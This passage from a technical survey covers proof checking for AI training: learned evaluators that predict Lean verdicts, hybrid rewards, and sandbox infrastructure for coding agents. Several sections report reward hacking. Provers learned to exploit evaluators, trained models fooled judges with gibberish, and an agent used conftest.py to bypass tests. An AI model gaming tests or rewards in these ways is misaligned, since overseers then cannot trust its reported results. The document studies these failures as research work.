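| Five whole proofs | 175 | 1.0 | – | 149 | 1.0 | – |
| Reflexion-style | 205 | 2.1 | $2.48 | 186 | 3.0 | $2.85 |
| COPRA-style | 209 | 6.8 | $2.32 | 193 | 9.3 | $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 212 | 4.2 | $0.77 | 202 | 5.4 | $1.36 |

VERITAS solves 86.9% of the problems with Haiku and 82.8% with Luna. It solves three more problems than the COPRA-style agent with Haiku, which is within the noise, and nine more with Luna. It also took at most about half as long per theorem, but that comparison favours VERITAS because all the methods seem to have started a new Lean process for every call. Keeping a process running between calls would help the COPRA-style agent most, because it makes the most calls.

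Some proofs needed no new model output. The program replaced the failing step of a rejected proof with automatic tactics from a fixed list, or tried such tactics on the open goal, and this solved 10 problems with Haiku and 17 with Luna. When Acharya and colleagues switched off all this automation, VERITAS solved only one problem fewer with each model, because the model could usually repair the same step itself in a later round. Lean calls per theorem fell without the automation, from 4.2 to 2.5 with Haiku and from 5.4 to 3.6 with Luna.

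With Lean's error messages hidden, Haiku solved 4 fewer problems and Luna solved 5 fewer. Stopping after the first round reduced their totals by 8 and 13, respectively. Without the tree of accepted beginnings, one model solved 2 fewer problems and the other solved 2 more. In this system, seeing the error messages and being able to try again helped more than continuing from the exact point of failure.

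### Proof sketches with gaps

Cutting a proof at its first error can discard correct work further down. In the example, an error in the case x = 3 would also remove a correct proof of the case x = −3. *MechMath* (2026) describes a tool called the Sorrifier that replaces only the failing block with `sorry`. The rest of the proof stays in place, the file compiles, and the goal at each `sorry` becomes a smaller problem to solve separately. The program has to check the file again after each replacement, and filling each gap takes further computation.

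Other systems leave gaps on purpose. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DSP+, a Lean successor to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Again a model turns an informal proof into a sketch, this time in Lean, that lists intermediate claims without proofs. If Lean rejects the statement of a claim, the program comments out the claim and the lines that depend on it. If a line inside the proof of a claim fails, the program replaces that line and its dependents with `sorry`. The model doesn't have to rewrite the sketch, but each repair requires another check.

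Each gap then goes to a tree search that uses Lean's `aesop` tactic, with single tactics suggested by the model BFS-Prover. The search runs inside Lean, in the gap's original context, because copying a goal into its own theorem can change its meaning. In one example, the sketch defined *b* as *n*/6 and claimed that *n* = 6*b*. In the copied version, *b* became a parameter with *n*/6 only as its default value, so *b* could be any number and the proof failed.

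DSP+ sampled BFS-Prover about 1,500 times per attempt at a theorem, on average. If Lean took 45 milliseconds to run each sample, an attempt would take a little over a minute on one core, and a problem on which all 1,024 attempts fail would take about 19 hours. But this step-level work let DSP+ solve more problems. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 74.2% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 47.5% when a fixed list of common tactics replaced BFS-Prover. With 1,024 attempts, DSP+ solved 79.5%.

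Cao and colleagues also report that reusing the header saves about 10 seconds per verification. That is a large share of the time needed to check a sketch, which contains little more than statements and `sorry`, but a small share of the time spent on a long search to fill the gaps.

*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) turns the gaps in a proof sketch into separate theorems. An extended version of Kimina Lean Server returns the sketch's syntax tree, and the program extracts every claim whose proof is `sorry`. A model tries to prove each claim directly, with up to 32 passes of self-correction by default. If that fails, another model writes a sketch for the claim, and the process repeats. Finally, the program inserts all the proofs into the original sketch.

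Checking a sketch this way is quick and shows that the claims together imply the theorem, but not that any of them is easier than the theorem. In one of Davis's examples, GPT-5 sketches a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The sketch has five gaps. The fifth is the original theorem with the other four claims available as assumptions, and the last line of the sketch just cites that fifth claim.

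Sometimes a gap has no proof because the sketch contains a wrong step. *ProofAug*, which works in Isabelle, responds by widening the gap. If Sledgehammer and the built-in tactics can't fill it, the program replaces the whole surrounding block with one larger gap and tries again, until only the original theorem is left. A gap inside two nested blocks can therefore use three Sledgehammer calls, or six minutes at the limit of 120 seconds each. This method lets the program keep the sound outer structure of a proof whose details are wrong.

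### Probing tactics in parallel

EasyProver, the proving system that InfiniLean serves, lets the model choose between whole proofs and single steps. Its agents edit complete proof files but can also call a tactic prober on one open goal. The prober runs many tactics and automatic tools on that goal in parallel and returns one that works.

Unlike VERITAS, the prober discards the error messages of failed candidates, because returning everything would fill the model's context with failures. In an example by Ganguly and colleagues, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the output of all the probes is about 30,000.

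Most of the extra checking consists of those failures. At InfiniLean's 0.2 seconds per check on a warm worker, probing 20 tactics would use four seconds of processor time. On 20 idle cores, the probes would finish in 0.2 seconds, probably before the model could propose and test a second tactic. On a busy machine, they would delay other agents. Ganguly and colleagues therefore limit each EasyProver process to 64 active sub-agents and 16 resource-intensive Lean queries at a time. Other interactive checks go to InfiniLean. When a copy of that service receives a proof for the first time, it presumably has to elaborate everything before the goal being tested.

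EasyProver, using Anthropic's model Fable 5 with no further training, proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Ganguly and colleagues did not test the system without the prober, or the same model with an ordinary Lean tool, because each variant would have required another full run. It is therefore unknown how much the parallel probing contributed to these results.

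## Predicting the verdict when exact checks are slow

All the designs so far wait for the proof assistant's verdict, but a model running on the GPUs could estimate it instead. Milikic and colleagues at EPFL argue for this from their own training run: "Slow checks and timeouts often leave GPUs waiting", and a proof that times out earns no reward even if it is correct. As the first section described, their GPUs spent about 40% of each training step waiting. If a model estimates the verdicts during that time, the GPUs do useful work and the step ends sooner.

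Researchers had already tried smaller versions of this. *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (2019) describes a neural network that predicted whether a rewriting step would succeed in the proof assistant HOL Light, without running the step. *SURGE* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well language models can substitute for running code, and some of its tasks involve predicting Lean's verdicts and error messages. Milikic and colleagues trained models specifically to predict Lean's verdicts and then used the predictions as rewards.

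### The two-stage evaluator

The training data consists of 4.84 million Lean programs, each with Lean's verdict and messages. To get enough wrong proofs, the team trained a model to generate further attempts at the same theorems. In the final collection, 44.8% of the programs are valid.

The first stage is a classifier with 8 billion parameters. It reads the whole program and outputs one token, "true" or "false", in a single pass through the model. If the probability of "true" is below 0.5, the evaluator rejects the program and stops there.

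Programs that pass go to a feedback model with 4 billion parameters. It copies out the program and inserts, as comments, the goals and errors that it expects Lean to report. For the failed attempt from the previous section, a correct prediction would look roughly like this:

```lean
theorem square_is_nine (x : ℤ) (h : x = 3 ∨ x = -3) : x ^ 2 = 9 := by
  /- goal: x ^ 2 = 9, with h : x = 3 ∨ x = -3 -/
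  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  /- goal: x ^ 2 = 9, with hpos : x = 3 -/
  · norm_num [hpos]
  /- goal: x ^ 2 = 9, with hneg : x = -3 -/
  · linarith
  /- error: linarith failed -/
```

The text stops at the first predicted error, and the evaluator rejects the program. If the model reaches the end of the proof without predicting an error, the evaluator accepts. Because both stages must accept, the feedback model can catch bad proofs that the classifier accepted, but it can't recover good ones that the classifier rejected.

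Milikic and colleagues tested the evaluators on 68,932 programs written by three public theorem-proving models. They also trained a much smaller classifier based on ModernBERT, a model with 395 million parameters. The speeds are for one H100, a data-centre GPU.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 59.2% | – |
| ModernBERT classifier | 58.6% | 264 |
| 8B classifier | 75.2% | 4.9 |
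| Feedback model | 85.1% | 3.3 |
| Two-stage evaluator | 87.8% | 3.5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the small classifier is slightly less accurate than rejecting every proof, because it accepts far too many bad ones. The 8B classifier also tends to accept too many bad proofs, and raising its threshold to 0.86 increases its accuracy to 83.1%. Sampling five predictions from the feedback model and requiring four to be positive increases the two-stage evaluator's accuracy to 88.8%, but the feedback stage then takes about four times as long.

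The two-stage evaluator's mistakes are mostly false acceptances. It accepts 97.4% of the valid proofs and, given its overall accuracy, about 19% of the invalid ones, so about 78% of the proofs it accepts on this benchmark are valid. That figure would be lower on harder problems. If only 9% of attempts were valid, as in the ProofNet part of the benchmark, the same error rates would make about two thirds of its acceptances wrong.

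One published example shows why invalid proofs are hard to spot. The proof cites a lemma, `orderOf_conj`, that does not exist in the library. Lean looks up the name and reports an error. The feedback model has to recall which names exist, and here it continued to the end of the proof and accepted it.

### Why the speeds are hard to compare

The evaluator on one GPU was 4.2 times as fast as the 64 Lean workers that labelled the benchmark, which processed 0.835 programs per second. Part of its speed comes from the classifier, which stopped about a third of the programs before the slower stage. The rest comes from generating the feedback faster. Most of the output repeats the input, so the serving software copies eight tokens at a time from the program and the feedback model only has to confirm them, which roughly triples the model's speed.

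The two rates measure different work, however, because Lean's verdicts are exact and the evaluator's are predictions. Lean's rate is an average over 26 hours of data collection, with up to 180 seconds allowed per command, while the evaluator's comes from a single run on about 3,400 programs. A GPU and 64 processor cores also have different prices, so the ratio of the rates is a poor guide to cost.

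The ratio also depends heavily on which proofs are checked. In the earlier comparison with Kimina Lean Server, the EPFL team's Lean pipeline checked about 5.6 proofs per second, faster than the evaluator's 3.5 on the benchmark. The evaluator's running time depends mainly on the length of the text, so a short proof that Lean takes a minute to check takes the evaluator no longer than any other short proof. Prediction is therefore most useful when many attempts are slow to check in Lean.

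### Mixing verdicts and predictions in training

For training, Milikic and colleagues run Lean and the evaluator at the same time and combine their results into a hybrid reward:

1. The prover writes 1,024 attempts, and the training program then unloads it from the eight GPUs.
2. The 64 Lean workers start checking the attempts, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Meanwhile, each GPU evaluates 128 of them.
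3. When the last prediction is ready, after 90 seconds on average, the program collects all the verdicts that Lean has returned so far. These cover about 43% of the attempts.
4. Predictions supply the rewards for the rest, and the program cancels the unfinished checks. An attempt that fails a simple text test, for example because it contains `sorry`, can't earn a positive reward from a prediction.

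After 90 seconds, Lean has finished about 440 attempts and can be working on at most 64 others. Roughly 500 of the predictions therefore replace checks that Lean hasn't started. Most of these unchecked attempts are probably ordinary proofs at the back of the queue, not unusually slow ones.

The eight GPUs together evaluate about 11 attempts per second. That is 1.4 per GPU, less than half the benchmark rate, because each GPU has to load two models to score only 128 programs. Scoring still takes 90 seconds instead of 420, which shortens the whole training step by 31%.

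Shortening Lean's time limit is a simpler way to save the same time. Milikic and colleagues tested this in a third arm, with a limit of 13 seconds per proof, which also brings scoring down to about 90 seconds. All three arms started from the same prover and trained on the same roughly 21,800 problems. The table shows the results on the 488 problems of miniF2F. Pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

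| Reward | Time per step | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 53.8 ± 0.6% | 72.8 ± 0.3% |
| Lean only, 60 s limit | 1,050 s | 62.4 ± 0.6% | 71.3 ± 0.8% |
| Hybrid | 720 s | 62.2 ± 0.8% | 72.4 ± 0.4% |
| Lean only, 13 s limit | 720 s | 59.8 ± 0.6% | 69.7 ± 1.1% |

The hybrid reward matches full Lean checking on pass@1 and takes about two thirds as long. The 13-second limit takes as little time as the hybrid but scores 2.4 points lower on pass@1 and 2.7 points lower on pass@32. So the predictions contain useful information, and the hybrid's gain isn't just from waiting less.

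The hybrid's lead over full Lean checking on pass@32 is less certain. It is about five problems, and the ranges in the table show only how much repeated tests of one trained prover vary. A second training run with the hybrid reward reached 62.7% and 72.1%, close to the first, but neither Lean-only arm had a second run.

Training the evaluator's two models also took about 730 GPU-hours. The hybrid reward saves about 125 GPU-hours over the roughly 170 steps of one run, so it takes about six such runs to save as much GPU time as the training used. This doesn't count the time needed to label the 4.84 million programs, which would take 64 Lean workers 10 days at a combined 5.6 programs per second, or 67 days at 0.835. A team can reuse the labels for some time as Lean is updated, though. When Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 attempts with both Lean 4.9 and Lean 4.15, only 1.1% of the verdicts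 changed.

The EPFL group used 64 workers, the most it could readily get on its shared cluster. A team with many more processors would save less, since Lean would be less of a bottleneck.

### When the prover exploits the evaluator

Training against an evaluator that predicts the verdict lets the prover earn rewards for invalid proofs. If the evaluator wrongly accepts some kind of proof, the reward makes that kind more common. Lean can have exploitable bugs too, but they are rare, while this evaluator accepts nearly a fifth of invalid proofs from the start.

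To look for this, Milikic and colleagues continued three runs to step 250: the hybrid run, one that used only the 8B classifier (with the stricter threshold) for predictions, and one that used only ModernBERT. They afterwards had Lean check every attempt from three points in the runs. The false-positive rate is the share of invalid proofs that the evaluator accepts.

| Evaluator in the hybrid reward | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Pass@1 after about 170 steps |
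|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| 8B classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The rate at which the 8B classifier accepted invalid proofs doubled. ModernBERT already accepted almost 88% of them at step 25, before the prover had learned much, and the prover trained with it ended up worse than before training. The two-stage evaluator did far better. Its rate rose by 7.9 points in the first 100 steps shown and by 3.2 in the next 125, so it seems to have been levelling off, but three measurements from one run aren't enough to tell whether it would stay there.

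The rise could also occur without exploitation, because the mistakes that remain as a prover improves may be harder for any evaluator to catch. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

How much damage false positives do depends on whether the model can learn to produce them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate*, analysed GRPO with random errors. They define

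*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. If *J* is positive, training still moves towards correct answers, only more slowly. At zero it drifts, and below zero it reverses. Their experiments on Python tasks with randomly flipped rewards showed the same boundary.

The prover in the ModernBERT run got worse, even though by this rule it should have improved. At step 250 the classifier accepted 99.6% of invalid proofs, so its own *J* was at most 0.004. But Lean supplied exact verdicts for a third of the attempts, which raises the *J* of the combined reward to about 0.33. The likely reason for the decline is that ModernBERT's errors weren't random and the prover learned to write the kinds of invalid proof that the classifier accepts.

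Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced this effect by training models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy stalled below the normal level. When it was "python", they began to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial false-positive rate did not predict whether accuracy would stall or collapse, so the two-stage evaluator's 17.8% at step 25 offers little reassurance about a much longer run.

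It's also unclear which kind of evaluator is hardest to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge answers to mathematics problems, and its results point the opposite way from EPFL's. A judge that wrote out its reasoning became more accurate after special training, but around step 450 the model being trained against it began to fool it with gibberish and single symbols such as "{". A judge that gave only a verdict showed no sign of exploitation.

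Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern as Milikic and colleagues in *SWE-World*, a system for training software agents. Their evaluator predicts the test report for a code change instead of running the tests, using a known correct fix as a guide. Training was stable when the evaluator reasoned before giving its verdict. Without that reasoning, the agents learned after about 20 steps to submit short, invalid changes that the evaluator accepted. One possible explanation is that following a proof or program line by line ties the verdict to its content, while free-form reasoning about a short answer is easier to mislead.

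The first of the EPFL design's two safeguards is that it still uses Lean's verdicts alongside the predicted ones. If the evaluator's error rates are the same on attempts Lean has not finished checking as on the others, an invalid proof had about a 10% chance of a positive verdict at step 25 and a 16% chance at step 250, compared with 18% and 29% using predictions alone. In a separate run that used only predictions, the prover reached 59.0% pass@1 and 70.7% pass@32, compared with 62.2% and 72.4% for the hybrid. The exact verdicts therefore appear to improve the prover, and they add no waiting time because Lean runs while the GPUs are busy.

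As a second safeguard, Lean checks the final results. All the miniF2F scores above are based on Lean's verdicts, so exploitation can waste training or weaken the prover, but no theorem counts as proved on a prediction alone. A team could also have Lean check a sample of each run's attempts afterwards and stop if the false-positive rate climbs. Milikic and colleagues suggest using the collected verdicts to update the evaluator between training cycles, but they haven't tried it.

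### Ordering candidates for exact checking

A safer use of the predictions is to decide which proofs Lean should check first. A wrong prediction then causes one unnecessary check or delays a good proof, but never produces a false verdict or a false reward.

Milikic and colleagues tested this by replaying the checks from their benchmark. They grouped the attempts by problem, about 27 to a group on ProofNet, and ranked those the two-stage evaluator accepted above the rest, using the classifier's score to break ties. The table covers only the 173 ProofNet groups that contain a valid proof and shows how many of them yield one within a given number of checks.

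| Lean checks per problem | Predicted order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 63.2% |
| 8 | 89.6% | 87.7% |

With one check per problem, the predicted order finds a valid proof for about 16 more problems than a random order. After eight checks, the difference falls to about three. Random order does well because these provers often solve a problem repeatedly if they can solve it at all. Its first check succeeds 47.9% of the time, so almost half the attempts in the average solvable group are valid. On miniF2F, the first check succeeds 83.9% of the time with the predicted order and 79.3% with a random one.

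An evaluator that picks the best candidate well can still be a bad source of rewards. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two evaluators of code changes. Using them to pick the best of several candidates raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards, the first gave steady improvement, but the second made training collapse. Selection only requires the best candidate to score highest, whereas a reward has to separate good attempts from bad ones throughout the group. The second evaluator did this less well, and its scores predicted the chance of success less accurately.

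Ranking also takes GPU time, because the evaluator has to process every candidate before Lean checks the first. At 3.5 programs per second, one GPU takes about eight seconds to process a group of 27. In that time, the pool of 64 Lean workers could check six or seven randomly chosen candidates, which would find more valid proofs than checking only the top-ranked one. Ranking makes more sense when the GPUs would otherwise be idle or when very few processors are available for Lean.

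## Running model-written code in sandboxes at scale

Unlike SWE-World, most systems that train coding models run the code. A coding rollout needs far more from its environment than a Lean proof does, because a coding agent works inside the environment for many minutes, changing files and starting programs.

A typical task asks the model to fix a bug in a real software project. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how Amazon trains models on such tasks:

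1. A service creates a sandbox from the task image, a packaged file system with the project's code as it stood before the fix and the software it needs.
2. The model runs commands and edits files in the sandbox over many turns.
3. The training program extracts the model's changes as a patch, a list of changed lines.
4. It applies the patch in a second sandbox, made from the same image, and runs the project's tests there.
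5. It turns the test results into a reward for GRPO and releases both sandboxes.

Files and running programs have to persist between commands. For example, a model may change to a subdirectory, set an environment variable and start a database in the background, then run a test that may need all three. Sandbox services therefore keep a shell, the program that interprets commands, running throughout the session, much as a REPL keeps an imported library loaded.

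A persistent shell doesn't exit after each command, so a sandbox service needs another way to tell when a command has finished and whether it worked. Sandman, Amazon's sandbox service, reads a status message after each command. In an earlier version, a message that arrived in two pieces could make a failed command look successful. When Yan and colleagues reproduced the fault, all 200 failing commands were reported as successful. Two weeks of production training used that version, and the records don't show how often the fault occurred.

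Grading needs a clean sandbox because a model can change more than the code under test. One of Amazon's agents used `conftest.py`, a file that configures Python's test runner, to bypass the tests. The training program now leaves such files out of the patch.

### Processes, containers and microVMs

The simplest sandbox is a subprocess, a program that the operating system starts with restrictions, such as access to only one directory. A container also gives the code its own view of processes and the network, and limits its use of processors and memory. All containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware (unrelated to Lean's kernel). A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to *Tide* (2026), microVMs are now the usual choice on platforms that host agents.

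A shared kernel is a risk even when nobody intends harm. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that an agent at DeepSeek ran the text-search program `grep` over the entire file system. The search reached a file that exposes the kernel's state, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so such a crash does not bring down the physical machine.

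The table combines two sets of tests. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, compared restricted processes with Docker containers during training, starting 128 sandboxes at once. Yan and colleagues tested four services, creating sandboxes one at a time. Three of the services run containers on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster, and the fourth restores microVMs from snapshots.

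| Sandbox | Start-up | Time per command |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process, 128 at once | 24 s | 0.25 s |
| Docker container, 128 at once | 89 s | 0.22 s |
| Container on Kubernetes, one at a time | 1.5–2.5 s | 0.003–0.21 s |
| Restored microVM, one at a time | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |

The command times in the top two rows include real work, while those in the bottom two are for a first command that does nothing.

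Stronger isolation doesn't necessarily slow start-up. The restored microVM resumes from saved memory, so it never boots. Even a full boot can take under 200 milliseconds, a figure *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for one hosted microVM service. A container on Kubernetes has to wait for a place on a machine, a network address and a readiness check. Sandman makes its first readiness check one second after the container starts, and that delay accounts for almost half of its 2.2-second start-up. However, the microVMs had the advantage of being smaller than the containers, and about a fifth of them needed a second try at the first command.

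Command latency seems to depend more on the route a command takes than on the type of sandbox, since it ranged from 3 to 206 milliseconds across the three container services.

Restricted processes start faster than containers under moderate load and need much less disk space. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks in Python projects, they used 178 megabytes per task, compared with 1.21 gigabytes for container images. But when Yuan and colleagues ran 256 sandboxes on one machine, start-up took 116 seconds, almost as long as for containers, and whole rollouts took longer than with containers (551 seconds compared with 431). Spreading the same 256 sandboxes over two machines cut start-up to 21 seconds. Yuan and colleagues warn that this type of isolation is less suitable for untrusted or malicious code, which a model in training could produce.

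MicroVMs need more memory than containers, but they run ordinary Linux software more faithfully than some lighter alternatives, such as gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training service that at first used only gVisor. As the tasks became more complex, a growing number ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, and the developers moved those tasks to microVMs.

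### What a rollout costs

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the time that the sandbox adds to a rollout with *S* actions:

*T* = *C* + *R* + (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₛ) + *O*

Here *C* is the time to create the sandbox, *R* is the further wait until it can run a command, *a*ᵢ is the time for action *i*, and *O* is the delay from the coordinating software. The formula excludes the time for model generation and reward computation.

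Five employees of Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, compared single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers on Kubernetes and cloud virtual machines by running the same fixed sequences of commands on each. Hosted sandboxes had the shortest cold starts. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included downloading a project and running its tests, the gap between cloud virtual machines and hosted sandboxes shrank to a factor of about 1.9.

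Rollouts of 150 steps took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds in total, or 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per step. The difference of 19.1 seconds adds up to about 5,300 worker-hours over a million rollouts.

In long rollouts, command latency can matter more than start-up time. Yan and colleagues ran do-nothing commands in real task images and measured median latencies of 2.0 milliseconds for Sandman, and 14.3 and 203.5 milliseconds for two open-source services, agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox. Over 150 commands, these latencies add up to 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds. The services' start-up times differed by only about one second.

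Even 30 seconds is a small part of most rollouts. The median container in DeepSeek's production system exists for 17.4 minutes, and the model uses most of that time. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, also reports that set-up and grading take little time on average but are occasionally very slow, which can delay a whole batch.

### Sandman: bursts, pacing and cleanup

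Amazon's team first used a managed Amazon service that offered one sandbox size and no custom task images. By default, the service also let clients end only 30 sessions per second. When many rollouts finished together, requests to end sessions reached about 117 per second, including retries, and some rollouts timed out.

Sandman runs on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster instead. It adds a small daemon, a background program, to each sandbox without changing the task image. The daemon needs only Python and the `bash` shell, which it keeps running, and it accepts commands over a direct network connection. With this connection, a new sandbox took 0.05 seconds to respond to its first command, compared with 2.3 seconds in an earlier design that sent commands through Kubernetes' own routing layer.

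One group of training runs requested 1.8 sandboxes per second on average but 132 in its busiest second. Each request passes through shared parts of the cluster that approve it, choose a machine and assign a network address. These parts can fail under a burst of requests even when plenty of processors are free. Sandman therefore releases requests at a limited rate and retries any that the cluster rejects.

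Yan and colleagues tested this with 10,000 requests at once. A sandbox counted as delivered when it had run its first command.

| Configuration | Half delivered | All delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Sandman, default settings, one run | 116 s | 308 s |
| agent-sandbox, tuned, one run | 198 s | 547 s |
| Sandman, no network protection, three runs | 100–104 s | 237–282 s |
| agent-sandbox, one client process, four runs | 241–275 s | 259–301 s |

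The times for full delivery overlap in the repeated runs, although the first two rows suggest a large advantage for Sandman. Sandman is more clearly ahead at the halfway point, which helps a training system that can start work on the first sandboxes while it waits for the rest. Amazon's engineers also spent more effort tuning their own system.

The same test gives stronger evidence for pacing itself. With default settings, agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 of the 10,000 sandboxes. Adding retries raised this to 6,459, and combining retries with pacing raised it to all 10,000.

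Cancelled requests can leave sandboxes running with no user. If a client gives up on a request after a minute and asks again, the cluster may still create a sandbox for the first request. In one stress test of an earlier version of Sandman, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than there were agents to use them. Sandman now follows every request to its end and either deletes the late sandbox or keeps it for another rollout. Yan and colleagues then started 300 requests and cancelled most of them at random moments. Sandman left no sandboxes behind, while OpenSandbox left 191 running, although the test had raised OpenSandbox's expiry time from ten minutes to four hours.

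In two weeks of October 2026, Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, which used older versions without pacing. In the best group of runs, an estimated 99.7% of attempts to start a session got a working sandbox, but only 69.5% did in the worst group, partly because failures led to repeated retries.

In sampled rollouts, the sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. Sandman keeps their full processor and memory allowance reserved while they wait. A sample of 198 sandboxes used on average 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. Amazon can tolerate this waste because in three of the four groups of runs, the sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs.

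### DSec: many more sandboxes per machine

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, uses this idle time by allocating sandboxes much more memory and processor time in total than the machines have. One DSec unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day, nearly as many as Sandman created in two weeks. Up to 380,000 run at once, and the unit can create more than 5,000 per second.

A single DSec machine has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. At the unit's average of about 1.6 terabytes of memory per machine, each container would get half a gigabyte, compared with the 8 gigabytes that a standard Sandman sandbox reserves. DSec can run this many sandboxes on one machine because about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor time they request.

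Fitting many microVMs on one machine takes extra work because each normally keeps its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. Sharing one copy reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test by Huang and colleagues. Crowding also slows programs that need quick responses. When other work used half of a machine's capacity, each step of a chess-playing task took 45% longer. Giving such tasks priority and keeping other work off the same physical cores reduced the slowdown to 17%.

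#### Layered images

In one week, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images, which contain the operating system's files, and 102,171 workspaces, which contain a task's code and special dependencies. Many sandboxes also need toolkits, such as the program that runs the agent. DSec stores base images, workspaces and toolkits as separate read-only layers. When it creates a sandbox, it stacks the layers and adds a writable one on top for the sandbox's own changes. A toolkit update therefore changes only one layer. If every workspace image included its own copy of the toolkit, an update could require rebuilding all 102,171 images.

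Most of an image is never read. In DeepSeek's sample, containers accessed between 4% and 13% of their image data, depending on the programming language. DSec therefore starts a sandbox before the image has arrived and fetches each piece from a shared file system on first use. Huang and colleagues tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines:

| Image loading | Time to finish all tasks | Written to disk per machine |
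|---|---|---|
| Full download first | over 60 min | over 1,600 GB |
| On demand | about 35 min | about 700 GB |
| Already on the machine | about 35 min | about 600 GB |

Amazon's team decided against on-demand loading because it would need extra software on every machine. The difference between its workload and DeepSeek's probably explains this choice. Each of Amazon's runs used only 24 to 88 images, and in one group of runs about 80% of requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request for it, so machines can usually keep copies. Within one of DeepSeek's jobs, the median container image serves only three sandboxes.

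#### Placement without central coordination

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DSec as giving up strong global consistency in order to scale. Several schedulers work independently from slightly outdated load reports, because knowing the exact load of every machine would require them to coordinate every decision, which is too slow for thousands of requests per second. For each sandbox, a scheduler picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least loaded.

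Without the random choice, every scheduler could pick the emptiest machine in the same outdated report, and thousands of sandboxes could arrive there at once. Two schedulers may still choose the same nearly full machine. The machine then accepts the first sandbox and rejects the second, and the second scheduler tries elsewhere. An outdated report can therefore delay a sandbox but shouldn't overload a machine.

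#### Logging and resumption

DeepSeek's GPU jobs often have to stop and make way for more urgent ones. In the design that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, DSec recorded every command and its result in order. The program that ran the agent was part of the GPU job, so an interruption ended it while the sandbox survived. After a restart, DSec returned the recorded results for the commands that had already run. Running them again could have done damage. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would have added it twice. (This replays one rollout's own history, unlike a cache that shares results between rollouts.)

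Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program that runs the agent has also run on DSec, outside the GPU job. After an interruption, the new GPU job reconnects to a rollout whose state is complete, so it doesn't need to replay the log.

The sandboxes would still occupy memory while they wait, so the training program uses DSec to pause them. DSec freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next command resumes the sandbox automatically. Huang and colleagues don't report how long pausing and resuming take.

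### Creating on demand, prewarming or reusing

Graviet and colleagues recommend pools of warm sandboxes that already contain the right image, project and libraries. A pool needs spare sandboxes for every image in use, because a warm coding sandbox serves only tasks with the same image, whereas a warm Lean process can check almost any theorem.

DSec keeps a warm pool of containers for short, self-contained programs, such as solutions to contest problems. This is the only one of its workloads that resembles Lean checking. DSec runs each program in an existing container, cleans up as well as it can, and then reuses the container.

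For bug-fixing tasks, much of the delay comes from downloading images. In Amazon's records, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Yan and colleagues tested prewarming for the grading sandboxes only. The typical wait fell from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, and a prewarmed sandbox was ready for 93–96% of gradings. But the total processor time reserved for sandboxes rose to 2.46 times its previous level, mostly because warm sandboxes sat unused.

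Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of GPUs. If sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, multiplying their cost by 2.46 adds between 2.5% and 5.8% of the GPU bill. Training would have to finish roughly 2–5% sooner to offset that, and Amazon's paired training runs were too few to show a lasting speedup. A shorter idle limit would reduce the added cost. In a simulation based on recorded requests, deleting warm sandboxes after 5 minutes without a request for their image, instead of 35, halved the idle time, and a sandbox was still ready at least 94% of the time.

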